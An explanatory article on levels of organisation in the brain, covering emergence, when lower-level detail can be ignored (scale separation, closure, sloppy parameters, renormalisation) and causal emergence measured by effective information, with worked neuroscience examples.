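# Levels of organisation in the brain and how to choose which ones to model

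## What are the levels of a brain, and what does it mean for cognition to emerge from them?

The human brain contains about 85 billion nerve cells, or neurons, connected at an estimated 10<sup>15</sup> contact points called synapses (*A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales*, 2026). Researchers study the brain at several scales. Some work out the structure of single proteins, some record the electrical activity of cells, and others scan whole regions while a volunteer does a task. Each scale has its own parts and regularities, and neuroscientists call it a level. Cognition, which covers perception, memory, reasoning, decision-making and the control of action, depends on all of these levels together.

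No model can include every level of the brain in full, so anyone modelling the brain has to choose which levels to include. That choice depends on what a level is, how levels affect one another, and how a whole brain can do things that none of its cells can.

### From ion channels to behaviour

Ion channels, proteins in a neuron's membrane, change the cell's voltage by letting charged atoms in and out. When enough positive charge enters, the neuron fires a spike, a voltage pulse of about a millisecond that runs down its output fibre to its synapses. There the cell releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical stored in packets called vesicles. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the next cell and opens channels in them, which shifts that cell's voltage. Densely connected neurons form circuits, circuits make up regions, and regions work together to produce behaviour.

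| Level | Typical size | Typical timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Ion channels and receptors | about 10 nanometres | microseconds to about 100 milliseconds |
| Synapses | about 1 micrometre | under a millisecond for release; seconds to hours for changes in strength |
| Neurons | about 100 micrometres, without the long output fibre | milliseconds |
| Circuits | about 1 millimetre | tens of milliseconds to seconds |
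| Regions and systems | 1 to 10 centimetres | tenths of a second to minutes |
| Behaviour | the whole body | tenths of a second to years |

In 1992, Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski arranged the levels by size, from the angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) to the metre, a span of ten powers of ten. The span in time is wider. *A spatially discretized convolutional neural mass model for studying meso-scale spatio-temporal transformations* (2026) places the release of neurotransmitter, which takes microseconds, at one end and degenerative disease, which takes years, at the other. Larger-scale processes do not always last longer. A change in a single synapse, a micrometre across, can outlast a night's sleep, which involves the entire brain.

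### Three meanings of "level"

The ladder of brain levels looks simple because it combines several ideas. In *Levels*, the philosopher Carl Craver (2015) separates them by asking what kind of thing is being sorted, what puts two things on different levels, and what puts two things on the same level.

If levels are defined by size, a synapse is at a lower level than a neuron because it is smaller, and any two things of similar size share a level even if they are unrelated. A small thing can still act on a large one. Craver's example is a five-millimetre louse on a thirteen-metre whale. The philosopher William Wimsatt conjectured in 1976 that nature is most regular and predictable at certain sizes, with gaps between them, but Craver notes that nobody has tested this.

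Craver defends levels of mechanism as the meaning of "level" that is central to neuroscience. A component sits one level below a mechanism if it is part of the mechanism and contributes to what the mechanism does. In his example of a rat learning a maze, each level contains working parts of the level above. The rat's spatial memory system includes the hippocampus, which forms something like a map of the maze. The map depends on lasting changes in the strength of hippocampal synapses, and those changes depend on NMDA receptors.

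Levels of mechanism are therefore local. A kidney cell is not on a lower level than the hippocampus, because it contributes nothing to what the hippocampus does. A given hippocampal cell may be a component in one of the region's activities and not in another, so researchers have to find out how many levels there are for each capacity. The arrangement of the components also matters. If someone rearranged the cells of a hippocampus into an arbitrary shape, its mass would stay the same but it would lose its ability to process information.

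The third meaning comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who set out his scheme in 1982. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives his three levels as the computational (what the system computes, and why), the algorithmic (which representations and steps it uses) and the implementational (what physical hardware carries out the steps). For example, a person choosing the option with the highest expected value could calculate and compare all the values, pick whichever option does best in the most likely case, or imagine a few outcomes of each option and average their values. These are three algorithms for one computation, and neurons or silicon could run any of them.

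Marr's levels are descriptions of the same system, and an algorithm is not part of a computation in the way that a synapse is part of a circuit. Craver points out that an algorithm's context determines which computation it performs. A device that subtracts will divide if its inputs are logarithms. In base 2, for example, the logarithms of 8 and 2 are 3 and 1. Their difference is 2, which is the logarithm of 4, or 8 divided by 2. Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanations object to treating Marr's levels as independent layers, and see each as a simplified view of a single mechanism with many levels.

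The distinction between size and abstraction matters in practice because a "higher-level model" can be a model of something larger, a more abstract model, or both. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of the whole cortex covers a large system with little abstraction. A one-line formula for the output of a single cell is small and abstract.

### Holding a location in mind

Working memory, the ability to keep a little information available for a few seconds, involves every level in the table. In a standard test, a target flashes somewhere on a screen, and after a short delay the subject has to look at where it was. In Marr's terms, the computation is to preserve the target's location while no input provides it.

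*Synaptic Effects of Dopamine Breakdown and Their Relation to Schizophrenia-Linked Working Memory Deficits* reports that when monkeys remember a location during a delay, neurons that represent it keep firing at about 40 spikes a second until the delay ends. These neurons are in the side of the prefrontal cortex and in a midbrain area that directs the eyes. A neuron cannot sustain this firing passively, because the voltage across its membrane leaks away with a time constant of around 20 milliseconds. A fraction e<sup>−t/20</sup> of a disturbance remains after t milliseconds, so after three seconds, or 150 time constants, less than one part in 10<sup>65</sup> is left.

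The usual explanation, proposed by the neuroscientist Patricia Goldman-Rakic, is that prefrontal cells with similar preferred locations form a circuit in which they excite one another, so their firing continues after the target has gone. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* describes how modellers later turned her proposal into a computational model, in which inhibitory cells balance the excitation and keep the activity from spreading to other locations. The activity persists only if the mutual excitation is strong enough. *Reproducing a decision-making network in a virtual visual discrimination task* reports that in a related network, which decides between two stimuli, lowering the relative strength of the mutually excitatory connections from 1.7 to 1.4 abolished the activity that normally persists after the stimulus.

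The type of receptor matters because self-excitation has to bridge the gaps between spikes. At 40 spikes a second, the gaps last 25 milliseconds. Current through fast AMPA receptors fades with a time constant of about 5 milliseconds, so less than 1% is left when the next spike comes. With a time constant of 50 milliseconds, 61% is left. The average drive from one synapse is roughly its firing rate multiplied by its time constant, so a fast synapse would need 400 spikes a second to match what the slow one delivers at 40. This simplified arithmetic ignores the limit on how far a receptor can open, but it agrees with the modelling results that *Plasticity of Persistent Activity and Its Constraints* reviews: networks with AMPA receptors alone sustain a memory only at unrealistically high firing rates. NMDA receptors are slow, and the slowest variety is most common in the prefrontal cortex.

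Drug experiments give some support for this. Drugs that block NMDA receptors greatly weaken persistent activity, and one of them, ketamine, reduces coordination between prefrontal neurons. But a dose of ketamine that reaches the whole brain cannot show that the prefrontal synapses are the ones that matter. Simulations can isolate a single property, and *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* simulates a circuit in which a patch of active cells represents the fly's direction. The patch stayed stable as the modellers shortened the synaptic time constant to about 50 milliseconds, but broke down well below that. Removing another feature of the NMDA receptor, its sensitivity to voltage, left the patch intact.

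Mechanisms other than slow synapses could also sustain activity. *Active intrinsic conductances in recurrent networks allow for long-lasting transients and sustained activity* argues that channels within each neuron can help a network stay active at realistic rates, and cites earlier work in which fast synapses were enough as long as the network received outside input. The circuit needs a slow process somewhere, and the NMDA receptor is the best-supported source of one in the prefrontal cortex.

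### Influence up and down

The receptor's time constant affects what a circuit can remember, and such effects can reach the whole brain. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, examine a model that represents a drug as a change in the speed of NMDA or GABA receptors (GABA is the brain's main inhibitory transmitter) or in how quickly neurons reduce their firing under steady input. The model averages these effects over a patch of cortex, then couples many such patches according to the brain's measured wiring. Changing the cellular settings can switch the simulated brain between wake-like activity and slow waves like those of anaesthesia or deep sleep. However, Bossard and colleagues caution that a match between the model and whole-brain signals does not identify a single molecular cause.

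Large systems also influence single cells. Small groups of neurons deep in the brain send fibres to wide areas and release neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how other neurons respond more than they excite or inhibit them directly. Acetylcholine, which such cells release across the cortex during waking, weakens the potassium currents that slow a neuron's firing, so the same input yields more spikes. *An In Vivo Assay of Synaptic Function Mediating Human Cognition* describes how dopamine from the midbrain shifts the balance of excitation and inhibition in the prefrontal cortex and steadies persistent activity there. The behaviour of a single receptor also depends on its surroundings. In a resting neuron, a magnesium ion blocks the NMDA receptor's channel, and the block weakens only once other inputs have raised the cell's voltage.

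The "downward" influence in the dopamine and magnesium cases is some parts of a system acting on other parts, rather than the whole acting on its parts. Craver argues that a mechanism cannot cause the activity of its own components, because that activity is already part of what the mechanism is doing, just as speaking a sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. Neither case conflicts with this. In the dopamine case, one group of cells acts on a separate group, since the midbrain cells are distinct from the prefrontal cells. In the case of the magnesium plug, other synapses on the cell raise its voltage.

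### Weak and strong emergence

The prefrontal circuit can hold a location for three seconds, although none of its neurons can do so alone. This is an example of emergence, in which a whole behaves in a regular way that its individual parts do not. Craver illustrates this modest idea with two crossed toothpicks, which can work as a lever although neither toothpick can alone. The disputes are about what else the word implies, and the central question is whether someone who knew everything about the parts and their interactions could work out what the whole does.

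Emergence is weak if the behaviour of the whole can, in principle, be derived from its parts. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, illustrates weak emergence with cellular automata such as the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. The rules don't include movement, but the gliders can be derived from the rules and the starting pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the philosopher Mark Bedau reserves the term "weak emergence" for cases where the only way to derive the whole from its parts is to simulate the parts step by step.

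Strong emergence holds where higher-level facts cannot be derived from lower-level ones even in principle. Chalmers thinks there is one clear case, conscious experience. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could not deduce what seeing red is like. He still expects brain states to fix conscious states, through extra laws of nature that connect the two. He expects the rest of biology to be deducible. Outside consciousness, the evidence for strong emergence is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin as saying there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for new fundamental powers or laws of this sort.

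Emergence can be weak even when the whole cannot be predicted from its parts in isolation. The Brains Blog's *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (2023) describes a case in which each brain region has its own function and a mental process is some combination of these functions. Researchers can work out the process from the separate functions when the regions interact weakly. When they interact heavily, researchers also have to study the interactions, which are still facts about the parts.

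In 2019 the neuroimaging researcher Federico Turkheimer and colleagues argued that models of the brain should rely on weak emergence alone. They criticised two theories: the free energy principle, on which the brain constantly combines predictions with sensory evidence, and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified causal whole. They class both as strongly emergent because their rules are only loosely connected to the biology. They argue that many such models can fit the same observations equally well. And if nothing about the parts explains the whole, the effect of changing a part can't be predicted, including how a drug will affect behaviour. They recommend building models up from biologically plausible units, and give the example of networks of coupled oscillators in which each unit represents a pair of neurons.

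The blogger Neuroskeptic, in Discover's *how emergent is the brain*, replied that strong emergence is something of a straw man, because hardly anyone believes that interactions among neurons could never explain the brain. The free energy principle, as Neuroskeptic understands it, treats signals from higher to lower areas as ordinary mechanism. Neuroskeptic seems right that the label doesn't fit. A theory that leaves out the biology may simply be at Marr's computational level, where many possible implementations are to be expected, and leaving out a mechanism is different from denying that there is one. The point about drugs still holds, since a model with no link from receptors to behaviour cannot predict what a change in receptors will do. Turkheimer has since used the term "emergent" more loosely. *A Complex Systems Perspective on Neuroimaging Studies of Behavior and Its Disorders* (Turkheimer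 and colleagues, 2021) describes emergent properties as following laws that are not reducible to those of the interacting elements, which sounds much like strong emergence.

### Necessary, sufficient and useful levels

If cognition emerges weakly, a complete account of the lower levels would in principle be enough to derive everything above them. A modeller would still have to choose which levels to include, and three terms help with that choice.

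A level is necessary for a prediction if the prediction fails without it. For example, predicting from first principles how a new NMDA-blocking drug will alter memory requires the receptor level, because a model without receptors has nothing for the drug to act on.

A level is sufficient if its variables alone can predict the outcome as accurately as required. For example, the slow NMDA activity of a decision circuit's two competing populations can be sufficient to predict which of two options the circuit will settle on, without modelling individual spikes.

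A level is useful if, given the available data and computing power, it improves a prediction or reduces the data or computation needed to make it. For example, recordings of prefrontal firing are useful for predicting where a monkey will look if they reduce the errors of a model that already predicts this fairly well from the monkey's past choices.

By definition, if one level is sufficient for a prediction, no other level is necessary for it, so if two levels are each sufficient, neither is necessary. "Necessary" here means needed in the model, not in the brain. A monkey without working NMDA receptors would probably fail the memory test, but a model of healthy monkeys can leave the receptors out because they work similarly across healthy animals and the model's other numbers already include their effect.

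All three terms are incomplete until someone specifies which quantity is to be predicted, how accurately, how far ahead and under what conditions. Bossard and colleagues similarly argue that a model's adequacy depends on the quantity to be explained, not on the amount of detail. A model can get a population's average activity right while missing every individual spike, and a model with detailed spikes can get the average wrong. Computing time also affects which model is more useful. Bossard and colleagues cite a spiking model of one human cerebral hemisphere that takes about 200 core-hours to simulate 10 seconds of activity. Trying a thousand parameter settings would take 200,000 core-hours, or about eleven days on the 768-core machine that ran it. A model of population averages may then be more useful, even if it is less accurate.

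How much detail a model can safely leave out depends partly on how widely the timescales of neighbouring levels differ, and philosophers disagree about how much a good explanation should keep. The conditions in which a model is used matter at least as much as its level of detail. Records of past performance may be enough to predict how often healthy adults forget a location after ten seconds. If the same adults take ketamine, those records may no longer be enough, because the drug changes how their receptors work.

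## When can the details below a level be ignored?

A model can leave out a lower level when that level affects the outcome only through variables the model already contains. For example, the motion of molecules in a kettle determines whether the water boils, but anyone who knows the temperature and the air pressure can ignore the individual molecules. Physicists, mathematicians and philosophers have each worked out closely related conditions under which such an omission is safe.

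### Scale separation

Scale separation occurs when processes differ so much in size, speed or energy, by orders of magnitude, that they become uncoupled. A model of the large or slow process can then leave out the small or fast one. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say that lasers and computers have scale separation but fluid turbulence does not.

A laser contains something like 10<sup>23</sup> atoms, all exchanging energy with the light. Near the threshold at which laser light appears, the light changes much more slowly than the atoms do. The atoms settle almost at once into a state that depends on the current light, so physicists can write each atom's state as a function of the light and substitute it into the equation for the light, which removes the atoms from the model.

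The error this introduces depends on the ratio of the two speeds. If a fast variable follows a slow one with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the slow one takes 500 milliseconds to change, the fast variable trails by about 5 milliseconds, or 1% of the change. With a time constant of 250 milliseconds, it would trail by about half the change, and the substitution would fail. In 2006 the neuroscientists Kong-Fatt Wong and Xiao-Jing Wang applied this reasoning to a simulated decision circuit of 2,000 spiking neurons. NMDA receptors were the slowest part of the circuit, so Wong and Wang assumed that everything else keeps up with the receptors. This reduced the circuit to two variables, one for the NMDA activity of each competing population.

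Engineers deliberately separate a computer's bits from the voltages beneath them. One older family of chips treats an input below 0.8 volts as a 0 and an input above 2 volts as a 1, and each circuit's output lands well inside one of those ranges. Inputs of 0.3 and 0.5 volts therefore have the same effect, and a program that simulates the computer only has to track the bits. A neuron's firing threshold is a little like this, since the neuron either spikes or doesn't. But neurons have no equivalent of the gap between 0.8 and 2 volts to keep them away from the threshold, so one small input can make a cell just below it fire.

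In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break up into smaller ones, and those break up again, until friction stops the smallest. Eddies of every size are active at once, so there is no gap between sizes where a model could leave out the smaller ones. Engineers often simulate the large eddies and use an approximate formula for the small ones, but the formula adds an error that they have to check case by case. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can predict the large scale without simulating the whole small scale.

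Only some of the brain's low-level details seem safe to ignore. Neurons release neurotransmitter so quickly that a model of a memory lasting seconds can usually treat release as instantaneous. Ion channels and receptors are harder to leave out, because the slowest of them can take longer to act than the circuit around them takes to change. It is not known whether the human brain as a whole has a scale below which detail stops mattering.

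### Merging states without loss

Modellers use scale separation as a rule of thumb for closure, which has an exact definition. A higher-level description has closure if its present state is enough to predict its next state without lower-level details.

Suppose a circuit that is remembering a location can be in one of three states. In A and B it holds the memory, with slightly different cells firing in each. In C it has permanently lost the memory. At each step the circuit moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state, so it is a Markov chain.

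| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A modeller who doesn't care which cells hold the memory can treat A and B as one state, "held". A and B are then microstates, and "held" is a macrostate that groups them. This is coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. Here it doesn't make predictions of whether the memory survives any less accurate, because A and B both lead to C with probability 0.2. "Held" therefore turns into "lost" with probability 0.2, regardless of how likely A and B each are. After three steps the memory survives with probability 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51%, whether it started in A or B. *Strong, Weak and Branching Bisimulation for Transition Systems and Markov Reward Chains* (2009) describes the general rule that states can share a macrostate if they have equal probabilities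 of moving to each macrostate.

We now raise B's probability of losing the memory to 0.6 and lower its probability of staying in B to 0.3. If a fraction q of the circuits that still hold the memory are in B, the probability of loss at the next step is 0.2(1 − q) + 0.6q, or 0.2 + 0.4q. This can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, but the merged model must replace it with one number. The natural choice is 0.4, because the circuits that still hold the memory approach an even split between A and B over time. The table shows the true probability that a circuit still holding the memory loses it at each step.

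| Step | Started in A | Started in B | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

After three steps, 32% of the circuits that started in A still hold the memory, compared with 11% of those that started in B. The merged model predicts 22% for both. If we can see only "held" or "lost", the circuit's history therefore helps predict what happens next, even though the detailed chain depends only on its present state. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) points out that higher-level variables in biological and cognitive systems can retain information about the past, which makes their laws more complicated than those of temperature or pressure.

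The merged model's error shrinks from step to step because the circuits keep switching between A and B. If they switch much faster than they lose the memory, merging is nearly exact. Suppose a circuit has an even chance of being in A or B after each step, and loses the memory with probability 0.002 from A and 0.006 from B. From the second step onwards, the probability of loss is 0.004 wherever the circuit started. A typical memory lasts about 250 steps, and the merged model is wrong only at the first step, by 0.002. Scale separation is therefore one way to get approximate closure. Merging also worked in the original chain, where nothing was especially fast or slow, because A and B were equally likely to lead to C. For chains between these cases, *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions* gives formal bounds on the error.

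Besides closure, a useful model needs macrostates that keep apart the outcomes the modeller wants to predict. Merging A, B and C into one state gives a perfectly closed model, because the circuit is certain to be in that state next, but the model contains no information about memory. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, observe that such total mergers satisfy tests of consistency between levels in general.

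### The same test for interventions

A merged model can fit ordinary data well and still fail under an intervention, a change made to the system from outside. If B is riskier than A, a modeller who studies only circuits evenly split between the two will find a loss probability of 0.4. A drug that pushed every circuit into B would raise it to 0.6, which the merged model would not predict.

The philosopher James Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls a lower-level variable conditionally irrelevant to an effect if it influences that effect on its own but makes no further difference once the value of the higher-level variable is fixed. To test this, one changes the lower-level variable while keeping the higher-level one the same. In his example, a pigeon pecks at red targets. The exact colour of the target matters, because the pigeon would not peck at a green one, but changing a red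 target from scarlet to maroon makes no difference.

In the memory circuit, the effect is losing the memory at the next step, the higher-level variable is whether the circuit holds the memory now, and the lower-level variable is whether it is in A or B. If the original table applies, an experimenter who puts some circuits into A and others into B finds a loss probability of 0.2 for both, so the difference between A and B is conditionally irrelevant. If B is riskier, the experimenter finds 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, and the difference is relevant. The rule for merging states compares the same probabilities, but for circuits that happen to be in A or B rather than circuits that someone has put there.

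Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, shows that the connection is general. Her condition is that, once the macrostate is given, adding the microstate doesn't change the probability of an outcome. An equation that predicts a higher-level variable from its own present value meets this condition, and so does a causal claim of Woodward's kind. *Software in the natural world* (2024) defines closure in terms of interventions, and McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reports that Fernando Rosas and colleagues proved this causal version equivalent to one based on prediction. Such results assume that the microstate is complete, but recordings of brains miss most cells. An unrecorded cell may influence both the recorded activity and the behaviour, so a variable that predicts behaviour well in a recording may have no effect on behaviour when an experimenter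 changes it.

Whether a detail can be ignored also depends on which effect is being explained. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) simulates a population of neurons that responds to images. Bars in one orientation trigger a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and bars in the other trigger a 30-hertz rhythm with the same probability. Someone who cares only about the rhythm can group an image containing both bars with an image containing only the rhythm-inducing bar, but has to keep the two apart if the pulse matters too. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) extends this reasoning to effects that are stable patterns across many outcomes rather than single events.

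Woodward accepts that lower-level detail may rarely be completely irrelevant, and allows weaker versions in which it is irrelevant for almost all of its values, or for the values that usually occur. Robertson imagines a pigeon that pecks at every red target except one that reflects light of exactly 653 nanometres. A modeller can exclude such an exception by adding a background condition, but finding the right condition may require looking at the lower level.

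The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects that, by Woodward's standards, higher-level explanations will always be impoverished, since they represent fewer of the features on which an outcome depends. Woodward replies that once the higher-level variables are given, the outcome may not depend on the missing features at all. This seems right, but it shows only that the higher-level explanation is no worse. Showing that it can be better requires a separate argument, such as those based on effective information, a measure of how much a system's present state determines its next one. Woodward also doubts that psychology fully meets his condition. He finds it plausible that neurobiological variables affect many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables stay the same, and in those cases he prefers an explanation that mixes the two levels.

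### Why a few combinations of parameters matter most

Modellers must also decide how much they need to know about a model's parameters, the fixed numbers in its equations, such as the strength of a synapse. A detailed circuit model can have hundreds of parameters, most of them unmeasured. In many models the overall behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the others. Physicists call the influential combinations stiff and the rest sloppy.

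To find how strongly different combinations of parameters affect a model's outputs, researchers take a set of parameters that works, change each one by a small percentage and calculate how the outputs respond. They combine the results in a matrix with one row and one column for each parameter. The matrix's eigenvectors are combinations of parameters whose effects on the error simply add up, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the outputs respond to that combination.

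In the memory circuit, for example, doubling a synapse's strength while halving its time constant leaves its average drive roughly unchanged. Let a and b be small fractional changes in strength and in time constant. If a researcher has a precise measurement of the drive and a crude one of the time constant, the total error might be (a + b)<sup>2</sup> + 0.01b<sup>2</sup>. The matrix for this error has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and its eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.005, a ratio of about 400. The stiff combination is close to the product of the two parameters, and the sloppy one is close to their ratio. Since the error grows with the square of the change, the sloppy combination can change about √400, or 20, times as much as the stiff one for the same loss of accuracy.

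In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues ran this analysis on 17 published models from systems biology, which describe processes such as signalling inside cells. All 17 were sloppy. Their eigenvalues typically spanned more than six powers of ten, so the sloppiest combination of parameters could vary about a thousand times as far as the stiffest. The team concluded that fitting a model to the system's collective behaviour often gives better predictions than measuring the parameters one at a time, even though the fit leaves most individual parameters uncertain.

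In 2013, Benjamin Machta and colleagues offered an explanation based on two models. One described particles hopping along a line, with a separate probability for each length of hop, and the other described a magnet, with a separate strength for each type of interaction. Observations at the finest scale constrained all the parameters about equally well. At later times or coarser resolution, most combinations of parameters became almost impossible to measure. For the particles, the combinations that could still be measured set the number of particles and how fast the cloud drifted and spread. For the magnet, they corresponded to temperature and magnetic field.

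Two rules for a randomly moving particle show how details can stop mattering over many steps. Under the first, the particle moves one place left or right with equal probability. Under the second, it stays where it is three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two places, left or right with equal probability. Both rules give an average squared movement of 1 per step. After one step, the chance of finding the particle at its starting point is 0% under the first rule and 75% under the second. After 100 steps, the chances are 7.96% and 7.99%. By then, the particle's probable position depends almost entirely on the average and spread of the individual steps.

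Models fitted to recordings from living neurons can also be sloppy. In 2015 Dagmara Panas and colleagues followed cultured rat neurons for several days and fitted statistical models to their joint activity. The models were sensitive mainly to the parameters of a small group of very active neurons, whose activity was steadier than that of the others. Sloppiness may also help explain why a crab's stomach circuit can produce the same rhythm with very different ion channel settings.

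A combination of parameters is sloppy only for particular outputs, though. In the synapse example, a researcher who also precisely measured how far the current falls between spikes would determine the time constant, and the ratio would no longer be sloppy. An analysis of normal behaviour therefore can't show that a parameter will be unimportant when a drug changes it.

### Coarse-graining recorded neurons

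Physicists use a procedure called renormalisation to find out which details fade at larger scales. They average a system over small blocks, rescale the result and repeat, checking which features remain. In 2019 Leenoy Meshulam, William Bialek and colleagues adapted the procedure to recordings of more than 1,000 neurons in the hippocampus of mice running along a virtual track. Physicists group the atoms in a magnet by position because each atom interacts mainly with its neighbours. Neighbouring neurons may have little to do with each other, so Meshulam and colleagues instead paired each neuron with the one whose activity was most correlated with its own. They added the activity of each pair together, then paired the pairs, and so on up to groups of 256.

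In the recordings, the variance of a group's total activity grew as roughly K<sup>1.4</sup>, where K is the number of neurons in the group. It would grow as K if the neurons were independent and as K<sup>2</sup> if they all rose and fell together. A group of 256 had about 2,350 times the variance of one neuron, compared with 256 times for independent neurons and 65,536 times for identical ones. The activity of larger groups also changed more slowly. A second analysis kept only the patterns of activity that explained the most variance. In that analysis, the distribution of activity approached a fixed shape that was not the bell curve expected from independent neurons.

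Averaging helps a model less when the variance of summed activity grows faster than the number of neurons, N. Rizi notes that random fluctuations in temperature shrink as 1/√N for N particles, which is why temperature is so well defined for a large object. By that rule, the average of 256 independent neurons would fluctuate 6% as much as a single neuron. In the hippocampus, the variance grows as N^1.4 and the figure is 19%, so a population average there is much less sharply defined.

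Guillermo Morales and colleagues reported similar scaling in many regions of the mouse brain in 2023, and argued that it comes from networks operating close to the edge of instability. But Mia Morrell and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a much simpler model can produce such scaling. Their simulated neurons were not connected to one another and only responded to a few shared, slowly changing signals. The scaling laws are real regularities, but we can't infer the mechanism from them.

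A relation between a group's size and its variance doesn't establish closure, because it doesn't show whether the group's present activity predicts its next activity, or whether stimulating one member has the same effect as stimulating another. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, give a reason to doubt the second condition. Statistical physics can disregard microscopic detail partly because it treats the parts as interchangeable, but the brain contains many types of neuron with different properties and connections.

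### Can one neuron change what a rat does?

The most direct test is to change one neuron's activity and see whether the animal's behaviour changes. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond when they detected a weak electric current in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They then used a fine electrode to make a single neuron fire a short burst of spikes. The rats responded more often than on trials with no stimulation, and on average the burst produced a response in about 5% of trials. Excitatory neurons had weak effects, and neurons that appeared to be inhibitory had stronger, more variable ones. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the experiment as evidence that very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour.

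A model that tracked only the region's total activity would probably miss this effect. Suppose the relevant patch of cortex has 20,000 neurons that each fire once a second. They produce about 4,000 spikes in a fifth of a second, and the stimulation adds perhaps a dozen. Cortical neurons are usually slightly correlated, and with an average correlation of just 0.01 the total would vary by about 900 spikes. If a rat responded whenever the total was unusually high, and did so on 20% of unstimulated trials, the dozen extra spikes would raise its response rate by less than half a percentage point. So either the rats were using something more specific than total activity, or the circuit amplified the burst. If the neurons were independent, the total would vary by only about √4,000, or 63 spikes, and the same rat would respond on about 26% of stimulated trials, which would be enough to account for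 the result.

A follow-up by Guy Doron, Brecht and colleagues in 2014 suggests that the pattern of spikes matters too. For excitatory neurons, rats detected irregular bursts more easily than regular ones, while the number of spikes in the burst made no difference. In Woodward's terms, spike timing was relevant to the rat's response even given the spike count, so a model that kept only each cell's spike count would also miss part of the effect.

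Sensitivity to single spikes can also be a reason to use a coarser model. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in the rat barrel cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons that receive its signal. They argued that a circuit this sensitive must be very noisy, because every stray spike sets off further changes. Precise spike patterns would then carry information unreliably, and the cortex would have to depend mainly on firing rates. On this view, a model that tried to predict every spike would soon fail, but one that predicted average rates could still succeed.

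London's argument is about what the cortex normally relies on. Even though Houweling and Brecht's rats had learned to detect artificial stimulation, stimulating a single neuron had no effect on about 95% of trials. A model of how often rats notice an ordinary touch to a whisker can probably treat any one cell's influence as noise. But a model that predicts what happens when an experimenter stimulates a chosen cell needs at least the cell's type and the timing of its spikes.

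## Can a coarser model be better than a more detailed one?

A merged model with closure predicts its own variables as well as the detailed model does. Some researchers go further and say that a coarser model can be better, in either a causal or a statistical sense. The causal claim, which is disputed, is that in some systems the states of a coarse description determine what happens next more strongly than the detailed states do, even for someone who knows every detail. The statistical claim is that a modeller who has to estimate parameters from limited data may predict better with a model that has fewer of them. This is a standard result, but how often it applies to the brain is an open question.

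### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) quantify the causal claim in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*. They say a system shows causal emergence when a coarse description of it has more effective information than the detailed one. Effective information measures, in bits, how much a system's present state determines its next one. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

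To calculate it, imagine an experimenter who puts the system into each of its n states equally often and notes which state comes next. Let p<sub>ij</sub> be the probability that state i leads to state j, and let q<sub>j</sub> be the average of that probability over all n starting states. Then

EI = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>ij</sub> / q<sub>j</sub>).

The more a state's effects differ from the average effect, the more it contributes to the total. The total is zero if every state leads to the same mix of next states, and it reaches its maximum, log<sub>2</sub> n, if each state leads with certainty to a different next state.

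Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, and state 4 always leads to itself. Averaged over the four starting states, the probability of ending in any particular state is 1/4. States 1, 2 and 3 therefore contribute log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or 0.415 bits each, and state 4 contributes log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. The system's effective information is the mean of these, 0.81 bits. Merging states 1 to 3 into one macrostate gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Its effective information is log<sub>2</sub> 2, or 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than that of the detailed description.

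*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) extends this example to any number of states that move at random among themselves, plus one that stays put. The merged version always has 1 bit of effective information, while the detailed version has less and less as the number of states grows, shrinking towards zero. With 1,000 states, the detailed version has about 0.01 bits.

A coarser model can have more effective information even when the detailed model has no randomness. Hoel describes a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both of its inputs were on. Each of the network's 64 states leads to exactly one next state, but many lead to the same one, so its effective information is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. Grouping the states into eight macrostates with distinct effects raises this to 3 bits out of a possible 3.

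### Why merging does not create information

In information theory, processing a signal cannot add information to it. *Emergence as the conversion of information* reports that many scientists conclude from this rule that coarse descriptions are useful only because people and computers have limited capacity. Causal emergence seems to break the rule, since anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the merged one.

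The difference between 0.81 and 1 doesn't break it, because the two calculations use different starting probabilities. The detailed calculation starts the system in each of the four states a quarter of the time. The merged calculation starts it in each of the two macrostates half the time, which means state 4 half the time and states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each. If both descriptions use the same starting probabilities, the difference disappears.

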